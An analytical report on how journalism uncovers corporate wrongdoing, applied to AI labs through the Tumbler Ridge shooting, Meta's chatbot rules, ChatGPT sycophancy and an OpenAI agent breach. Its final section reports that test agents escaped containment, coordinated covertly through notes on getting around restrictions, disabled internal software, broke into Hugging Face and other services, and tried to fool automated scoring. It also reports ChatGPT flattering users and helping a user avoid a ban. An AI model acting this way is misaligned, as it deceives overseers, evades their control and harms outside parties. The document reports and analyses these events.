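| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The last column weights each case by the settlements and fines that followed, with a cap on the largest so that Enron and a few others do not dominate the results. The media's share nearly doubles because the frauds journalists found were large. In an internet appendix, Dyck and colleagues report that the median case found by the media cost $145.5 million, compared with a median of $34 million for all 152 cases.

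The researchers counted a case as a media discovery only if the article did not attribute its information to anyone, named or unnamed. A case would therefore count for the media even if an employee had tipped off the reporter, who then confirmed the story from public filings and left the employee out of the article. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. If five of the 20 media cases began with such a tip, the media's share would fall to 10% and the employees' would rise to 20%. In 13 of the 20, the article showed that the journalists had made the discovery.

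The same rule also leaves out much of what journalists do. Under it, employees would have received the credit for Carreyrou's Theranos article because he cited them, even though their complaints to the government had produced no visible result before he published. The rule about short sellers can also take credit away from reporters. In 1997 Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the San Francisco Chronicle, found a major accounting irregularity in the filings of the electronics company 3Com, but Dyck and colleagues reassigned the case to short sellers because so many investors had been betting against the company. Those investors may have suspected trouble without speaking to Greenberg.

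### What happened to the employees and the journalists

Dyck and colleagues looked more closely at 27 cases in which employees exposed the fraud, one more than in their main count. In 10 of them, the employee stayed anonymous. In 14 of the other 17 (82%), the employee reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their responsibilities changed significantly. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, said, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't."

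Employees came forward more often when they could be paid for it. People who expose fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30% of the money it recovers, a rule that matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees uncovered 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds but only 19 of the 135 in other industries. But a 2002 law that strengthened protection against dismissal had no visible benefit. Employees uncovered 18% of the frauds before the law and 13% after it, though the later figure represents only five cases.

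Journalists did better. The researchers compared 17 reporters who had broken fraud stories with 154 colleagues in similar jobs at the same outlets. Three years later, similar shares of the two groups had moved up (24% of the fraud reporters and 22% of their colleagues), but only one of the 17 had moved down, compared with 26% of the colleagues. All 17 had written about companies that later paid substantial settlements, so the sample excludes reporters who spent a year on a suspicion that came to nothing.

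### How often the press comes first

Miller's *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (2006) distinguished original investigation from "rebroadcasting", in which reporters pass on allegations already made in lawsuits or by analysts or auditors. The Columbia Journalism Review's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007) described the results. Of 263 accounting frauds that the SEC confirmed between 1987 and 2002, 75 appeared in the press before the company or the SEC announced anything. Most of the 75 were rebroadcasts. Reporters did original work, largely from non-public sources, in about 27 of the 263 cases, just over 10%.

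Share prices fell by an average of 12.6% after articles with new information and barely moved after articles that rebroadcast earlier reports, apparently because investors already knew what those articles contained.

Miller's figure for original reporting is close to that of Dyck and colleagues, whose 20 media cases make up 9% of all 216 frauds. The figures are similar even though Dyck and colleagues studied much larger companies. They report that the median firm in their sample was worth about $3.5 billion, compared with $262 million in SEC cases like Miller's.

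Both figures may make the press look more effective than it is. CJR cites an SEC official who said in the early 1990s that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press. Some frauds are therefore on Miller's list only because a reporter found them, while frauds that reporters missed were less likely to be included. CJR also points out that nobody counted the reporters' false alarms, so these studies don't show how often journalists accused honest companies.

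### What happens when a newspaper closes

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (*When the local newspaper leaves town*, 2022) used the closure of 33 US daily newspapers to study how companies behave when fewer reporters are watching. They collected records of 26,450 violations of federal rules, more than half of them concerning workplace safety, at 10,647 factories, shops, mines and other facilities belonging to listed companies. They found that local facilities had 1.1% more violations and 15.2% higher penalties in the three years after a closure.

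The method, called difference-in-differences, compares two changes. If violations rise by five a year in a county that lost its newspaper and by three a year in similar counties that did not, the estimated effect of the closure is an increase of two a year. The researchers compared each facility with its own past and with facilities elsewhere in the same state in the same year, so neither a permanently dangerous factory nor a statewide crackdown can explain the result.

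A local recession still might, because it could bankrupt the newspaper and also make factories cut their safety budgets. Heese and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this:

- Before the closures, violations had followed the same trend in both groups of counties.
- The increase was concentrated among large companies and those that local papers had covered heavily, although smaller companies in the same counties faced the same economy.
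- It was also concentrated in counties that had few newspapers to begin with.
- When the researchers assigned the closures to random years, the effect almost disappeared.

They also studied newspaper closures linked to the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website. Craigslist took advertising revenue from newspapers and made closures more likely, but it had no obvious connection with safety in local factories. These closures were also followed by more violations.

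The two headline percentages are easy to misread because both measures are logarithmic. The researchers added one to each number before taking the logarithm so that they could include the many facilities with no violations in a given year. On that scale, going from no violations to one raises the violations measure by 0.69, and going from no penalty to $15,000, roughly the median, raises the penalties measure by 9.6. If closures made one violation with a $15,000 penalty 1.6 percentage points more likely each year, the two measures would rise by about 0.011 and 0.15, almost exactly the published results. The penalties percentage is therefore larger mostly because of the scale, and it is not evidence that violations became more serious. The average facility had 0.16 violations a year, so 0.016 more would be an increase of about 10%, not 1.1%.

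The study counts only violations that regulators caught. If newspapers had mainly helped regulators find violations, the count should have fallen when the newspapers closed. It rose, so the loss of deterrence probably outweighed any loss of detection. More inspections could also have raised the count, but the researchers found no significant change in workplace-safety inspections. Toxic releases also rose by about 18% at the facilities for which the researchers had data, and because companies report those releases themselves, that increase does not depend on an inspector's visit.

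Heese and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on whether the press disciplines companies had mixed results. Russian companies improved their governance after critical coverage in the British and American press, but US companies did not change executives' pay after critical coverage of it. Gurun and Butler found that local newspapers slant their coverage in favour of local companies, which buy advertising from them. Even a newspaper that favours a local company can deter some misconduct, because managers can't be sure that the favourable coverage will continue.

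*When Spotlights Fade* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. It followed about 950,000 financial advisers and studied 247 newspaper closures, many more than Heese and colleagues had. After a closure, local advisers were 19% more likely to commit misconduct, relative to the average rate. The researchers repeated the analysis with newer methods designed for closures that happen in different years. Older methods can go wrong by comparing a county that has just lost its newspaper with one that lost its newspaper earlier and is still affected.

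Li and colleagues also found evidence of how the deterrence works. After closures, misconduct had less influence on whether an adviser left the job, so advisers had less to fear from it. They cite a working paper by Han, Pan and Zhang that studied 19 closures and also found more misconduct afterward.

Digital news sites "didn't make much of a difference" to local corruption after newspapers closed, according to CJR's *When Local Newspapers Die, Corruption Festers* (2025).

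### What happens when a violation becomes public

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied the effects of increased publicity. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded $40,000 or, in some regions, $45,000. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but is far more likely to get a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened around employers just above and just below the threshold, and measure the effect of the publicity almost as if OSHA had chosen the cases at random. Johnson notes in later slides that OSHA had not announced the threshold, so employers had no reason to negotiate their fines to just below it.

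After an OSHA press release, other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres had 73% fewer violations. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the research, compares this with the 48% drop that typically follows an OSHA inspection of the workplace itself. Johnson estimates that one release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections, partly because a release reaches many employers at once.

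This is evidence only of deterrence, because OSHA had already found the violations and the improvement came from neighbouring employers that wanted to avoid similar publicity. The effect was larger where local newspapers were strong. Employers did not improve where unions were weak, according to the American Economic Association. Johnson attributes the improvement to employers' fear of what their workers would do with the information.

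OSHA finds violations only at the workplaces it inspects, and a press release may change which ones those are, a weakness Johnson discusses in an online appendix. If a release prompted workers at the most dangerous sites to call in inspectors, the remaining workplaces would be safer than the inspection records suggest. The true effect would then be larger than estimated, though it would be smaller if inspectors shifted to safer sites instead.

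### Applying the results to AI labs

None of these studies included a frontier AI lab, and their evidence on detection applies least well to such labs. Accounting fraud leaves traces in documents that listed companies have to publish, and Greenberg used such traces to catch 3Com. A lab that quietly weakens a safeguard may publish nothing that a reporter could check. Miller found that the press is more likely to cover frauds that interest many readers and are cheap to identify and investigate. Safety failures at a famous lab may interest many readers, but they are rarely cheap to investigate.

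The sample of 216 frauds included engineering hazards when investors sued over them. Dyck and colleagues report that maintenance workers at America West Airlines made an unusually large number of complaints to the FAA's safety hotline during a labour dispute, and that the airline later paid a $5 million fine. Galatis's case at Northeast Utilities also concerned operating safety. Employees exposed both problems, but two cases are too few to support a general conclusion.

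Private ownership is another difference. OpenAI and Anthropic spent years as private companies with no duty to publish quarterly accounts, though Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company. Dyck and colleagues built their list from a kind of class action that investors in private companies rarely bring, so it would probably have omitted a private fraud like Theranos. Heese and colleagues also left out private companies, which had paid about 31% of all the penalties in their source.

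There are also too few frontier AI labs for this kind of statistical study. Heese and colleagues could compare facilities that had lost a newspaper with thousands that had not. The same national and international outlets cover every major lab, so there are no similar labs without press coverage to compare them with. An average from thousands of factories is also a poor guide to how one company will react. *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On*, a study of companies' voluntary social programmes, found that firms responded differently to the decline of their local newspapers.

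The evidence on deterrence is somewhat more encouraging. The newspaper closures had the most effect on large and heavily covered companies, and frontier AI labs get plenty of coverage. But the deterrence in these studies depended on someone who could punish those exposed, such as a regulator, an employer who might fire a dishonest adviser, or a union. Where no law requires a particular safeguard, customers, investors or the lab's own staff have to penalize a lab exposed for lacking it. AI researchers rarely have a union, but their skills are scarce, which may give them similar bargaining power.

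Fear of exposure could also make a lab more secretive. A factory can't easily stop OSHA from inspecting its machines, but a lab worried about a leaked test report can skip the test or not write down the result. Neither the closure studies nor Johnson's would detect this.

The largest gap in these studies is that they lack the total number of failures, including those that stayed hidden. Dyck and colleagues can say that the media found 20 of 216 known frauds, but not what share of all frauds the media found.

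Economists have estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. They studied what happened after Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002. About a fifth of large listed US companies had recently been its clients, and new auditors, investors and reporters examined their accounts with unusual suspicion. The economists compared how much fraud then surfaced at these companies with how much surfaced elsewhere. If only a third of frauds come to light, 216 known frauds would imply about 650 in total, and the media's share would fall from 9% of known frauds to 3% of all frauds. AI labs have never been through a comparable search, so a list of the safety failures that reporters have revealed can't yet be used to estimate what share of failures they detect.

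## Reporting on harm from chatbots in public use

Three investigations into chatbots already in public use are documented well enough to trace who knew about a problem, how it became public and what the company did next. The Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's decision not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Reuters on Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to children, and The New York Times on ChatGPT users who lost touch with reality. Nobody can yet count the failures at AI labs that reporters missed.

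### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and then five pupils and a teaching assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge. Ten days later the Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. According to The Decoder's summary of the article, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, some of the dozen or so employees who discussed the account had urged senior managers to contact the police, but the managers decided against it.

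OpenAI told AP (2026) that it referred users to the police only when a case involved an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Someone who describes shootings for days without naming a place or a date could be a credible danger and still not meet this test, because nothing shows that an attack is imminent. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not found credible and imminent planning in the account.

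The police learned of the account only after the attack, though before the public did. They named the shooter on 11 February. A couple of hours later, OpenAI met British Columbia officials to discuss possibly opening an office in Canada, and did not mention the account. The next day it asked the province how to reach the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The province said that OpenAI told no member of the government it might have evidence about the shootings, Global News reported. The premier, David Eby, said the time frame made him angry, according to the radio station CJME.

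OpenAI's staff at the 11 February meeting may not have known about the account, since the name had only just become public. But the Journal's article came eight days after the company's request. The next day, the RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

The public learned of the ban, the staff's debate and the content of the conversations only from reporters. OpenAI disclosed other facts, but only after the Journal published its article.

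| What the public learned | Who made it public | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 and considered calling the police | The Wall Street Journal, 20 February 2026 | Confirmed the same day |
| Some employees urged managers to call the police | The Wall Street Journal, 20 February | O'Leary acknowledged a human review but did not mention a disagreement |
| The shooter had a second account | OpenAI, in O'Leary's letter of 26 February | Says it found the account after the police released the name |
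| OpenAI had loosened its criteria for calling the police | OpenAI, in the same letter | Dates the change only to "several months ago" |
| What the shooter and ChatGPT wrote to each other | Mother Jones, 24 September | Declined to answer the reporter's questions |

The Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT stayed secret for more than seven months. Announcing a lawsuit against OpenAI, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused the province's request for them, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). Three days later, Mother Jones published an account by Mark Follman, who had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people who knew about it, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026).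 Follman described long fantasies about mass killing and discussions of firearms. ChatGPT sometimes refused to answer, but by his account it also helped the shooter avoid another ban.

*‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) points out that Follman's article does not disclose its sources. Readers therefore cannot tell who chose the portions he saw. Follman spent months asking OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. Bond reports that the company says it did not know about that account until after the shooting. That suggests no employee had connected the account with the banned user, but an automated system could still have flagged it.

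Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa four days after the Journal's article. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, they said they would legislate through two new bills on privacy and online harms if the company did not change its practices quickly. In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, referrals to local helplines, and further work on the criteria for calling the police. She also wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under its current criteria, because a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack.

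In March Solomon asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to have the company reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, as Osman reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026). By 10 April Canada's AI Safety Institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Altman apologized to the town later that month. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026).

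The New York Times (2026) reported that victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April and survivors filed 30 more in September. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI has asked to have dozens of the claims dismissed, arguing that they belong in British Columbia's courts rather than California's.

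Canadian law has not changed yet. Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, as Ridder reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have a protocol for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). The bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

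In a column titled *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist, a critic of OpenAI, argued for more openness about how companies handle such accounts rather than more reports to the police. The Journal started with a killer and worked back to a warning, so its story could not show how many other people OpenAI had banned for similar messages who never hurt anyone. If there were thousands, a threshold low enough to catch this user would also have sent the police to the homes of many harmless ones. Readers would need that number to judge whether the old threshold was unreasonable, and only OpenAI could supply it.

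### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Reporters had found Meta's chatbots flirting with teenagers before Reuters took up the subject, and Meta could have treated those conversations as malfunctions. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out the answers that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots.

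Under these rules a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could also write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and invent a disease for a living British royal as long as it added that the claim was untrue. According to the document, the acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", but Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, along with its chief ethicist. That approval made it hard for Meta to call romantic conversations with children a malfunction.

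Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions earlier that month, the company deleted the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", though Meta's own lawyers had approved the rules. Stone acknowledged that the company enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently, and said it had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about. Meta declined to release the new version, so outsiders could not check the changes.

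The software developer Simon Willison (2025) understood why Meta had kept the document confidential. But he wrote that such documents are among the best descriptions available of how these systems are supposed to behave, and that he would like labs to be more open about the decisions in them.

Senator Edward Markey cited the Reuters story in a letter to Meta as evidence that the company "has no regard for child safety". He had written to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about its chatbots in September 2023. Markey said that Meta had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. According to Horwitz, the company revised them slightly sooner, once it knew that a reporter had the document.

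### ChatGPT users in crisis

Horwitz's story relied on a document, while The New York Times used interviews for its account of OpenAI. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some had the company's approval to speak, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

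In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI executives began receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said on the record that these emails alerted the company to behaviour it had not seen before. At the time OpenAI was checking conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

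A month later the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions, selected a handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and compared them in an A/B test, which assigns different versions to different users. Users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, then tried HH and found it too flattering and too eager to keep the conversation going.

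OpenAI released HH anyway, on Friday 25 April. Users mocked its flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. OpenAI went back to the March version, GG, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Altman conceded publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic, meaning too prone to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

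Some parts of this account are better sourced than others. Four employees described users' preference for HH, and three described an internal channel that Model Behavior set up to discuss the flattery. One member of that team reported its verdict that HH "felt off". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, spoke on the record about the later rush to find the cause.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. They also reported on Adam Raine, a California teenager who talked to ChatGPT about suicide for weeks and took his own life in April. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable,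 it was foreseen". Years before, she had tested an earlier model and seen disturbing answers about suicide and eating disorders.

OpenAI replied partly by letting executives give interviews. A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defended the company's interest in whether people return, saying it shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". She also said the safeguards had become more reliable in long conversations. Outside experts agreed that GPT-5, the default model from August, handled people in distress better. But in October Turley told all employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to four people who could see the message. The message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

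### Why these failures reached reporters

People harmed by chatbots, or their families, can contact journalists, and some ChatGPT users did so at the chatbot's suggestion. Kashmir Hill recounted in The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* that ChatGPT repeatedly told people caught up in conspiracy theories or distress to email her.

Users also have their own copy of what the chatbot wrote, so a reporter can read it without a leak from the company. The reporter needs no technical training to see that something is wrong when a chatbot tells an accountant that he lives in a simulation. Tumbler Ridge was harder to report on because the user was dead and OpenAI would not release the logs, which is one reason the conversations became public much later than the ban did.

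Lawsuits add public court files, which reporters can quote even when a company refuses to comment, but those files are not always independent of earlier reporting. Within days of the Journal's article, the law firm Edelson published *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a page that summarised the Journal's findings and invited victims' relatives to get in touch. A claim that appears in both a newspaper and a later complaint may come from a single source, unless the lawyers have obtained their own evidence.

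Many employees knew about these decisions, and some had argued against them. A reporter is more likely to find a second source among a dozen people than among the five who might read a test report, and the company has more trouble working out who talked. Someone who lost an internal argument also has a motive to tell a reporter about it. But people tend to come forward when events have proved them right, so reporters hear less about warnings that turned out to be wrong.

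These advantages help reporters find cases but not count them. The Times found nearly 50 people in crisis. OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. That figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them ill. Psychiatrists who spoke to the Times thought the company might be understating the risk, but nobody outside OpenAI could have produced an estimate without access to the conversations.

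### How much change the stories caused

Meta's deletion is the easiest change to attribute to a news story. The company said it removed the passages after Reuters sent questions. It did so within weeks, and nothing in the record suggests that a court or regulator had asked about the document first.

The Times investigation, by contrast, came too late to have caused the improvements it describes. Users' complaints had led OpenAI to withdraw HH in two days, GPT-5 came out in August, and another update in October made the model better at recognising distress. Earlier journalism may have contributed, though no one can say how much. For example, an article by Hill about people whom ChatGPT had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. But OpenAI also had the emails to Altman, its own staff's objections, the Raine lawsuit and a study with the Massachusetts Institute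 of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

For Tumbler Ridge, the answer differs from one change to the next. O'Leary attributed the new commitments to her company's meeting with the ministers, but the ministers called that meeting because of the Journal's reporting. This fits the finding by Protess and colleagues that investigations mostly get results when officials take them up. Edelson's page shows that the article also contributed to the families' lawsuits, so they were not a wholly separate pressure on the company.

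OpenAI may have loosened its criteria for calling the police before the shooting. O'Leary's letter said the change had been made "several months" earlier, and Global News asked OpenAI for the exact date but did not get one. If the change did come before the shooting, the Journal deserves no credit for it. It would also mean that OpenAI decided its old rule was too strict but apparently did not review the accounts it had already closed. Solomon asked for that review in March.

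Bill C-34 has several causes. It would also ban social media accounts for children under 16, as Geist notes in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), and that has little to do with OpenAI's decision in June 2025. Marc Miller, the responsible minister, cited the killings in Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill in committee. The public did not know of any link between the killings and ChatGPT until the Journal's article, though the killings would have shocked Canada without it. That link helped prompt the bill, but the bill may not settle the issue the article raised. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, objected that restricting who can use chatbots would not establish what companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour.

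A company's internal documents can show what makes it act. Horwitz and Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize for their reporting on Meta, which also covered fraudulent advertising. According to internal documents in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion, and chose to do it only where lawmakers insisted. Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits there, and it complied. Stone denied that Meta acts only when forced.

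When Reuters asked about two accounts that Meta employees had flagged months earlier as among the worst scammers, the company removed them. Deleting a few passages from a rulebook is about as easy. Making a chatbot less flattering is harder for a company because people may use it less, and OpenAI was already trying to win users back a month before the Times published its story.

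## Reporting on testing and security inside OpenAI

ChatGPT users can show reporters what the chatbot wrote, but nobody outside OpenAI can see a model fail in the company's internal tests unless the failure damages something the company doesn't own.

Until 2026, reporters learned about OpenAI's testing mostly from insiders. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. The title of Futurism's summary of the story, *We basically failed at the process*, quotes an insider. According to the Sun Journal's reprint, an OpenAI representative acknowledged that time had been tight but said that the company's leaders had agreed on a "fallback plan" beforehand and fully supported the testing team. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had once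 taken months. Neither story identified a danger that the shorter tests had missed, so readers had to decide whether rushing the tests was itself a failure.

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online chat room where OpenAI employees discussed their technology. Managers told the staff at a meeting that April but decided not to tell the public, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident*. The breach stayed secret until The New York Times revealed it in July 2024, fifteen months after the meeting.

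### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing how well they could hack.

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company wrote that an AI agent had broken in, that it did not know which model was behind the attack, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement.

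Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but it gave no dates, and a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had noticed the breach while it was happening. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that OpenAI had not said how long the models had access before anyone noticed.

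OpenAI disclosed some of its agents' misbehaviour itself. The day before, it had described how a different unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Some commentators took the Hugging Face announcement as a boast about the models' capabilities. Holmes, Drew and Efrati reported a more worried mood inside the company in *Why OpenAI’s Hugging Face AI Hack Spooked Employees*.

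Forlini (2026) noted in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that by 24 July neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about it on 23 July. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, publicly called for more detail.

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), published that same day, cited Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, as saying that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Two unnamed people said OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement. A spokeswoman for OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them when Reuters asked.

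OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, which makes it possible to check most of the story.

| What Reuters reported on 24 July | Who said so | What later came out |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July | Wolf, by name | OpenAI gave the same dates |
| An agent first tried to get out around 9 July | Two unnamed people | OpenAI's account starts on 8 July |
| OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until after 16 July | Two unnamed people | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
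| The companies first communicated about the attack around 20 July | Wolf and three unnamed people | OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data |
| An agent had earlier left notes on how to get around OpenAI's restrictions | Three unnamed people | OpenAI described agents leaving notes for one another from May onwards |
| Monitoring systems had stopped working in earlier tests because of a disconnection | One unnamed person | Still rests on that person |
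| Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch | One unnamed person | Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but did not name the FBI |

The claims with at least two sources held up well. The contact on 17 July might be one of the inaccuracies the spokeswoman meant, but it does not change the main finding that OpenAI took more than a week to notice. The two claims that nobody has fully confirmed each came from a single person, which supports the rule that a second source should confirm an account.

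Reuters also stated what it could not establish, such as what had prompted OpenAI to search its logs. OpenAI later explained that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 19 July.

On 28 July the chief technology officer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had also hacked one of its customers, and confirmed this to Axios (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). In an update dated the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services. Hugging Face published its own 23-page report at about that time (Fortune, 2026). On 5 August OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference how the agents had been communicating. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had passed notes for months before the attack.

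### The warning signs

The facts in OpenAI's August report were more damaging than anything reporters had published by then. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and found that some agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face.

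Another alert came on 5 July, after the agents had disabled a piece of internal software. OpenAI took the software offline, repaired it, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the report, OpenAI explained that the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the agents' message board or understood what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings and quoted OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

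OpenAI also let in three outside researchers. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, a safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

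Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the models broke in to get the solutions to their test. They found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly looking for ways to fool the automated scoring, which the agents wrongly expected to check how they had got those answers. The researchers based this finding on more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. A reporter relying on unnamed sources would have had little chance of discovering it.

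The researchers were much less able to find out what people at OpenAI had done. They spent six days on the premises and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, so their work left out the early signs in May, nearly all the events of June, and OpenAI's own investigation. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information from what they published. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they pointed out.

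OpenAI's report did not fill this gap, because the company said it was still separately reviewing its response to earlier incidents. By the end of August the public could read two detailed accounts of the agents' behaviour but knew very little about what senior managers had been told. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the outside investigation.

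### The employees who warned executives

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) reported that, months before the break-in, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

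The headline is slightly unfair, since the executives did answer. But if the story is right, they understood the objection and prioritized the release date anyway, which is arguably worse than not reading an email.

The reporters saw the emails, so their account does not depend on anyone's memory of them. But they described the emails without publishing them, and the employees spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the subject. Readers can't tell exactly when the employees wrote, how specific they were, or what else the executives said. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

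No official report has confirmed that the employees gave these warnings. OpenAI's August report does support their concerns, because it shows that the company's monitoring was inadequate, as Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. But, as with Tumbler Ridge, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar warnings turned out to be wrong.

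The newspaper's explanation also differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI says the people who saw the early signs and those who could have acted on them did not share what they knew. The newspaper reported that executives knew of a weakness and accepted it to keep to a schedule. Both could be true, but they call for different remedies. OpenAI promised to centralise its response to incidents, which should help information reach the right people but would not stop an executive who already has it from deciding to go ahead.

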